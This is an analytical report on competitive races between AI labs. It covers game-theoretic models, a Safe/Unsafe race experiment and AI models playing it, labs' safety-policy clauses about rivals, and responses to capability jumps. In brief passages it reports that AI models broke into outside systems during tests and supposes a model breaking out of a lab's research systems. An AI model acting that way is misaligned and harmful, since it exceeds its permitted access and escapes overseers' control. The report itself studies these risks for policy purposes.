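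Armstrong and colleagues had concluded the opposite about information. In their model, when µ and e are both 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability and a 67% chance if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns a competitor is close behind cuts its safety level to stay ahead, while a team with a large lead can be careful without losing it.

The two results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Information helps them judge how close the race is, but unlike the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they have no later chance to reward restraint or punish cheating. In practice, a lab that reports its progress may both frighten a close competitor and make an agreement easier to police. It could limit the alarm by letting evaluators confirm that it has paused without publishing how capable its unreleased models are.

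Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this, because labs publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

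Stopping for good is harder to coordinate than pausing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high enough, each lab wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the danger passes a definite limit. If they find out slowly, each prefers to stop second, because the first to stop loses ground until the other notices. Economists call this a war of attrition. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster.

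If each lab thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two labs willing to stop will probably do so.

Faster detection doesn't always help when trust between the labs is intermediate. A lab that stops first loses less because its rival notices sooner, but a lab also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both labs stop at once, and a further improvement can restore it.

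At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure all his competitors would join, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. These statements are weak evidence, since neither man had to give anything up to make them. OpenAI's slowdown in August, which it partly reversed within weeks, is closer to the model with pauses than to the one in which stopping is permanent.

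### Why the models disagree, and what would settle it

The models differ most in where the danger comes from. Gan adds up the hazards of all the labs, so one lab that stops removes nearly a third of the total even if its rivals ignore it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced AI matters, so a lab that stops while level with a racing rival removes none of the danger. Records of serious incidents could help show which assumption is closer to the truth. If AI systems some months behind the best cause many of the incidents, adding up the hazards makes sense. In summer 2026, several labs reported that their AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, which suggests this kind of danger doesn't come from one leader alone. A loss of control that only the most capable AI could cause would fit Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better.

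In Gan's model with three or more labs, the value of second place determines the direction of the response. Researchers could estimate it from how a lab's revenue, staff and market value change after a competitor overtakes it. If customers switch to the new leader but return as soon as their old supplier catches up, a month's lead matters little and κ is low, whereas κ is high if the leader keeps them. Share prices will make this easier to measure once more labs are public companies, though they will also reflect investors' guesses about regulation.

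Economists also disagree about the effect of adding a competitor. In the main version of Gan's model, labs devote 11% of their computing capacity to capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed as more firms share it. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that extra players make everyone less reckless. In that model, an activity is safe up to an unknown threshold, beyond which it threatens all the players. They all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If that is right, the number of labs matters less than whether the least careful one would ever slow down, and its behaviour after a competitor's pause would be more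 informative than the average lab's.

The models disagree about the effect of the number of labs partly because they treat the danger from a new lab differently. Gan's main version divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each is responsible for a smaller share as others join. When Gan instead gives every lab the same hazard however many there are, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

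All the arguments for slowing down depend on safety improving in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed rate. In Gan's, it accumulates every month, even with no computing capacity set aside for it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms must fund safety with money they could spend on speed. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause will achieve less than it does in Gan's model. If safety knowledge doesn't grow at all in that model, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. A lab that pauses could test whether safety research depends on newer models by recording which safety problems its researchers solve during the pause and whether they needed a stronger model to solve them.

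The most useful data on rivals' responses would be dates that labs now keep private, such as when they started, paused and finished each training run and when they learned of a competitor's progress. With these dates, researchers could check whether a follower slowed down after catching up and measure how long a lab could race before anyone noticed. They can't learn either from release dates, because a lab may hold a finished model for months or release an old one in response to a competitor's news.

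## Behavioural experiments on races between safe and unsafe development

AI labs keep most of their decisions private, but experimenters can set the payoffs and record every move. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. Their experiment is probably the most direct test so far of whether people slow down when a competitor does.

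### The rules, and two predictions that failed

The researchers paired each participant at random with a stranger. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

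The winner of a race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. Each group had a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and the chance of a setback was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept the small payments from each round.

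Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

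The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference in Unsafe play between the groups may be an effect of risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

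### How players answered a Safe move

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Such patterns are more likely than confirmed predictions to be flukes. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. The coefficient was 0.607, which means that an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by e^0.607, or about 1.8. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the opponent's move would raise that chance to about 65%.

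That figure applies to a player whose own last move was Safe. The table uses the study's other coefficients for the remaining cases. The 50% chance of Unsafe after both players chose Safe is an assumption, chosen because it roughly reproduces the overall average of 58%.

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Chance that the player chooses Unsafe next, if level | If one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
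| Safe | Safe | 50% | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 65% | 66% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 45% | 41% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 69% | 65% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe did so again 69% of the time if their opponent had also played Unsafe, and 45% of the time if the opponent had played Safe. People therefore partly matched restraint, but a lab that counted on its rivals doing so would often be wrong.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second analysis, which allowed each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers matched strangers at random, so much of the similarity within pairs probably came from the players' reactions to each other, in which case 0.282 is too low. The data don't show whether it is, because every move depended on everything that had happened before it. A cleaner test would pair people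 with a computer-controlled opponent that switches to Safe in a randomly chosen round.

The paper's title overstates the effect of falling behind. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This case should worry a cautious leader, because a follower who has been careful so far may see the leader's caution as a chance to catch up. But players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly less likely to repeat it if they were behind (last two rows of the table). In a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. The evidence that followers exploit restraint is therefore weaker than the evidence that people match it.

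People who opened with Unsafe also had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later, although this result was only marginally significant. A competitor that was reckless from the start may therefore be less likely to match another lab's restraint.

### Why copying can beat unconditional caution

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population of players who each follow one of four strategies. Two of them, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, ignore the opponent. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random.

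The payoffs for the two strategies that ignore the opponent explain much of the result. These are average points per race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe opponent | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe opponent | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unconditional restraint is never an equilibrium in the model, because a rival can exploit it at very little risk. At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, a player facing an Always Safe opponent earns more by always being safe than by always being unsafe, but earns even more by opening with one Unsafe move and then copying the opponent. This keeps the player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player runs only a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59.

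When players strongly favour whatever earns more, Always Unsafe dominates at 10%, copying with an Unsafe start at 60%, and copying with a Safe start at 90%. The last result depends on an odd feature of the game, which is that only a winner can face the setback. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Always Unsafe opponent stays half a step behind and never wins, so over nine rounds they keep about 17 points, compared with the 7 expected from racing. A real lab that came second would not be protected from a catastrophe that its rival caused.

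The model also predicts poorly how much people respond to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. People actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that players are nearly indifferent to earnings, so that someone comparing two strategies whose earnings differ by 50 points would pick the better one only 62% of the time. With that much randomness, almost any set of strategies would produce rates not far from half.

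### What a £2 race leaves out

An Unsafe move earned under three pence more than a Safe one in the same round. Participants might take risks for fun, or choose Safe because they give up so little money by doing so. Lab managers answer to investors and employees and could lose the company, so the small stakes in the experiment could bias the results in either direction.

Having only two players probably makes matching a rival's restraint look easier than it is, because the single opponent could answer a Safe move directly. With three labs, a lab that wants to match one rival's restraint still has to keep up with the other, which is why rivals slowed so little in Gan's model. The players also saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is much more than labs see of each other.

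The experiment's biggest omission is a danger shared by both players. A setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so one player's caution did not protect the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect firms to match a competitor's restraint partly because a catastrophe would hurt all of them. Adding a shared risk to the experiment might strengthen matching, since each player would have more reason to avoid disaster, but it might also encourage players to free-ride on an opponent's caution while racing ahead.

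### Who tries hardest in a patent race

Economists had already run experiments on races to invent something, in which players spend money to advance. Nothing the players do is dangerous, so these experiments measure how much effort they make but not how careful they are.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's (1987) model of a race. The model predicts that the leader invests more than the follower and that both invest more as the gap narrows. Zizzo found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the predicted way.

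Later experiments agree better with the prediction about close races. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races, choosing an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. Average effort was about 1.7 for players who were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) also found that investment was highest when competitors were close, and that most races moved towards a single entrenched leader.

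A leader that slows down lets a follower draw level, and competitors try hardest when they are level. The patent races therefore suggest that a leading lab's restraint could turn a settled contest into a close one. Airlines, however, copied the market leader more than they copied other carriers, which suggested that restraint would spread most easily from a leading lab.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which players who were level with their rival shared all of a monopolist's profit, half of it or none. The less they earned while level, the more they invested in getting ahead. Players who were behind invested less as those earnings fell, especially when the game was likely to end soon, because catching up was worth less to them. If customers treat the best AI models as interchangeable and force prices down,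 a lab that lets its rival catch up should expect a hard race afterwards.

How close players are to the finish also affects whether they cooperate. In an experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie describe, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate early on, but stopped as they neared the end. Labs that believe a decisive breakthrough is close may likewise be less willing to match a rival's pause than they would have been a few years earlier.

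Followers in Kassab and Xie's patent races often gave up, whereas careful followers in the AI race became somewhat more likely to take risks. One explanation is that catching up cost money in the patent races, while the faster option in the AI race also paid more. A lab that has fallen behind might therefore spend less on research than the leader and still be the most tempted to skip safety tests.

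### AI models and role-players as stand-ins

Pham and colleagues had AI models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56% and differed from one another far more than separate runs of most models did.

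The models also differed in how they reacted to their opponents. Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts about the race and measured how much the prediction relied on each one. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. It accounted for 43% for Claude Opus 5, even though that model wasn't matching its opponent's moves. It nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and Safe when it was high, and so did its opponent, which was a copy of the same model.

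In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so adding competitors did not steadily increase risk-taking. The payments also changed with the number of players, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Simulations like these can't yet predict what a lab would do. Telling a model that its executive was risk-loving rather than risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the researcher's description of the company can determine the result. In a comprehension test by Pham and colleagues, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The models also played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model rarely met a reckless one. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which used AI models in a three-party game about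 regulation, also ran every player in a given game on the same model.

Role-play exercises use people and allow much richer decisions. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are impressions of whole games and don't show how often one company's team slowed down after another did. Facilitators could measure this by logging each team's moves.

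Other exercises are less relevant to how rivals would respond to one lab's restraint. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a version in which AI abilities accelerate at the pace the scenario forecasts, so that version is poorly suited to testing whether one lab's restraint would slow the field. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, a policy research organisation, participants play senior US security officials advising the president, and nobody has to decide what a rival lab would do.

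## What developers' written policies say about rivals

Several AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, with clauses on what the company will or may do if a competitor behaves in a certain way. The company can rewrite these clauses at any time, so they are weaker evidence than its actions, but they show which facts about rivals it thinks should change its behaviour.

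### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

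Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

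Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 24, 2026) dropped the company's promise to stop if it can't make a more advanced model safe, regardless of what its rivals do. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Some of its promises remain unconditional, such as maintaining its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

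The change matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Version 2.2 required it to hold back unless it found that a rival was being reckless, while version 3.0 requires it to hold back only if it finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Labs know little about each other's unreleased models, so what Anthropic must do without such a finding could decide many cases.

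Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

### What Appendix A promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out its rules on rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix covers three situations. The first two concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

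Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or if Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, so capabilities that would normally grow ninefold in a year by some measure would grow 81-fold. Since July, Anthropic has not counted cases where progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would be far slower without automation.

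In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. Anthropic promises that it would then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can also make that argument. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay until it does.

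The third applies to models of any capability. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Fudenberg and Koh's leader, who slows until a rival catches up and then keeps pace with it, would behave much as the first two promises require. But Anthropic's promise still applies after a rival catches up only if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful. If Anthropic is level with its rivals and even one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case, it has made no promise to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out.

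If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to appoint directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

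Anthropic decides whether each situation applies, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. Even its own progress is hard to judge. On November 10, 2026, the company stated in its prospectus that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Appendix A refers to models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it matters which models the company has in mind and when it expects them, and the prospectus specifies neither.

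It is open to dispute whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July 15. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of 2, from the figures in Anthropic's private report. Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's public assessment because they could help other developers go faster. To tell whether Anthropic's promise to delay is in force, a rival therefore needs information that Anthropic has strong reason to withhold.

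The appendix is also a poor forecast of what Anthropic will do, because it sets only a minimum. On November 30 the company delayed the general release of its latest model by six weeks, and it might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei announced the delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

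### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among nine complaints about Anthropic, alleging that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the policy needed flexibility and that Anthropic had made other sacrifices for safety, including delaying Mythos. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told Time more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

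Calvin has a point, because a unilateral promise matters only if it holds when competitors press ahead. Anthropic was also early in dropping its promise to stop. When it described the danger of pausing while careless rivals continued, it added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the threshold for which such a promise would have mattered most. But the old promise was weaker than its reputation suggested, since the footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival.

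Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is stronger if only the most advanced AI is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, than if every lab adds to the danger, as in Gan's main model.

The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because a lab doesn't lose its research staff or its influence in six weeks. Any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the argument to conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, and several labs may do so at once.

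### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

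The exception covers the most dangerous models too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the update, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

OpenAI's clause has a clearer trigger than Anthropic's, because outsiders can see a release but not a lead in unreleased models. Its default is also stricter, since the requirements stay in force until a rival's conduct justifies changing them. But a rival's conduct can only loosen those requirements, whereas Anthropic promises to match a more careful competitor.

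OpenAI announced in August 2026, during the Astra slowdown, that it would revise the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as another version in preparation. The changes it announced concern training more than release. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and closer monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention rivals or any change to the adjustment clause.

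The reasoning behind the clause doesn't apply well to training. Once attackers can use a rival's hacking model, a second one may add little to what they can do. But if a model breaks out of OpenAI's own research systems, a breakout at another lab doesn't reduce the damage. A rival's carelessness might therefore justify weaker limits on customers without giving OpenAI an excuse to save the 20%.

### Other clauses on rivals

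In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a project and start helping it if the project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is the only one of these rules under which a company would respond to a rival's capability jump by ceasing to compete. However, OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and few companies are likely to conclude that their strongest competitor shares their values.

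Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month also depended on rivals, but less explicitly. Its most serious category was for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's would no longer be unique, so a rival's release could relax Meta's rule without Meta deciding to change it.

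| Policy | Trigger | Who judges | Response | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no rival will soon | Anthropic | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained or its lead ends | Regular risk reports |
| Anthropic, with careful rivals | All rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Anthropic | Must match them, delaying if necessary | Regular risk reports |
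| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | A rival has a clearly better safeguard at similar cost | Anthropic | Must try to match it, but need not delay | Regular risk reports |
| Anthropic, relying on rivals' risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and rivals would pose much of it anyway | Anthropic, including its board and the Trust if this is a major reason | May go ahead | Comparison with rivals, reasons, and efforts to encourage regulation |
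| OpenAI, 2025 framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards, but must stay stricter than the rival | Public acknowledgement |
| OpenAI, 2018 Charter | A careful project with similar values nears AGI first | OpenAI | Must stop competing and help | None specified |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | May not adopt its own | None specific to rivals |
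| Meta, 2025 | Other tools already enable the same attack | Meta | May place its model in a lower category | None specific to rivals |

### What happens when two policies meet

Suppose we could score a lab's safeguards from 0 to 10, and labs A and B both start at 8. Each has a rule like OpenAI's. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, the rule lets the lab lower its own to one point above the rival's.

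Neither lab A nor lab B can lower its safeguards first, because neither has a rival with weaker safeguards to cite as justification. If a third lab releases a model with weaker safeguards, both may lower theirs almost to its level. For example, if the third lab's safeguards are at 3, A and B may both drop to 4, but no lower.

This changes if the labs misjudge each other. Suppose each underrates the other's safeguards by two points.

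| Step | Lab that moves | Rival's true score | Score the lab believes | Lab's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Both labs halve or nearly halve their safeguards even though no careless lab started the process, and each believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two. If they underrated each other by only one point, neither would cut its safeguards. The rule is therefore safe only if the required margin is at least as large as the labs' errors in rating each other. Those errors could easily be large, because a lab knows all its own safeguards but sees only what its rivals publish. OpenAI's test of whether a change meaningfully increases the overall risk may not prevent these cuts either, since each of the four could pass on its own even if all four together would fail.

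Rules that tighten when rivals are careful can be hard to set in motion. If two developers both promise to match careful rivals, as Anthropic does, they can hold each other to a high standard once both have reached it. But if neither can yet show that its models are safe, neither promise applies and both may go ahead. One of them can break the deadlock by meeting the standard first and proving it, which obliges the other to follow.

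That works less well as the field grows, because Anthropic's second promise applies only if every close competitor is careful. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, all four would be careful only 41% of the time. A single careless lab would free Anthropic from its promise to match the other three.

The Charter and Anthropic's first promise would complement each other. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and OpenAI accepted it as the kind of project the Charter describes, OpenAI would stop competing. Anthropic would then be more likely to keep its lead, and its obligation to delay could last until it had shown that the risk was contained. If OpenAI kept competing, it could end that obligation by catching up.

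Anthropic's current policy would oblige it to try to match a better safeguard at OpenAI, but OpenAI's 2025 clause creates no such duty in return. Either company could, though, relax its precautions in response to the other. If OpenAI released a highly capable model with weak safeguards, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. If Anthropic then released one with even weaker safeguards, OpenAI could cite that as grounds for lowering its own. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, and Anthropic would have to explain how far its rivals' behaviour had influenced its decision. Outsiders would then have the companies' own accounts of their reasons, which they can't get from the timing of releases.

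## How developers responded to a rival's capability jump

Capability jumps are the easiest moves to study because they are public and journalists look for a reaction. In four well-documented cases, a rival acted publicly within three weeks. But at least two of the products that seemed to be responses were already in development before the jump. The table counts days from the launch that marked the jump.

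| Jump | First visible response | First product launch | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), November 30, 2022 | Google reassigned teams, within 21 days | Bard, announced after 68 days | Technology yes, product unclear |
| R1 (DeepSeek), January 20, 2025 | OpenAI promised earlier releases, after 8 days | o3-mini, after 11 days | Yes |
| Gemini 3 (Google), November 18, 2025 | OpenAI declared a "code red", after 13 days | GPT-5.2, after 23 days | Yes |
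| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 3, 2026 | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, after 19 days | The same | Probably |

### ChatGPT and Google

ChatGPT threatened Google's main business because people could ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. Google's leadership declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, December 21, 2022). 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved staff from several departments to build AI products. He also brought founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin into several meetings about speeding up AI development, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

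Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. It built Bard on LaMDA, a language model it had shown in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but never released widely. Google was now hurrying, whereas its executives had previously been publicly cautious about adding AI features (SiliconANGLE, 2022). *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) reports that by April 2023 Pichai was stressing those flaws on television. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a jump making a rival release something it would otherwise have held back for longer.

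### DeepSeek R1 and the American labs

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model with open weights. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

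Investors took several days to react to DeepSeek's R1. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% between the market close on January 24 and the close on January 27. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote "We will pull up some releases", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*.

Altman had announced the timing of OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3-mini, before R1 came out, so its launch three days after that post doesn't show that he kept his word. On January 17, he thanked outside researchers for testing o3-mini's safety and said the launch was about "a couple of weeks" away, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. OpenAI launched the model on January 31, exactly two weeks later.

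R1 probably had more effect on OpenAI's open-weights policy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that by February 1 Altman was saying OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Taboga counts such releases by American labs as partly a response to R1. If so, OpenAI took more than six months to match DeepSeek's openness.

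### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent his staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He told them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

GPT-5.2 followed on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it had been in the works "for many months" and that the code red was not why it was coming out that week. OpenAI also said that customers had been testing the model for several weeks. If so, it was finished before the memo, as Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. OpenAI had a reason to play down any panic, but it named some testers, including the software companies Notion and Box, so a false account would have been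 easy to expose. Simo conceded that the code red had helped with the release.

The memo therefore changed what people at OpenAI worked on more than it changed the launch date. It also slowed some projects down, because a lab that hurries to defend its chatbot has fewer people and chips for agents. Responding to a rival's jump doesn't speed up everything a lab does.

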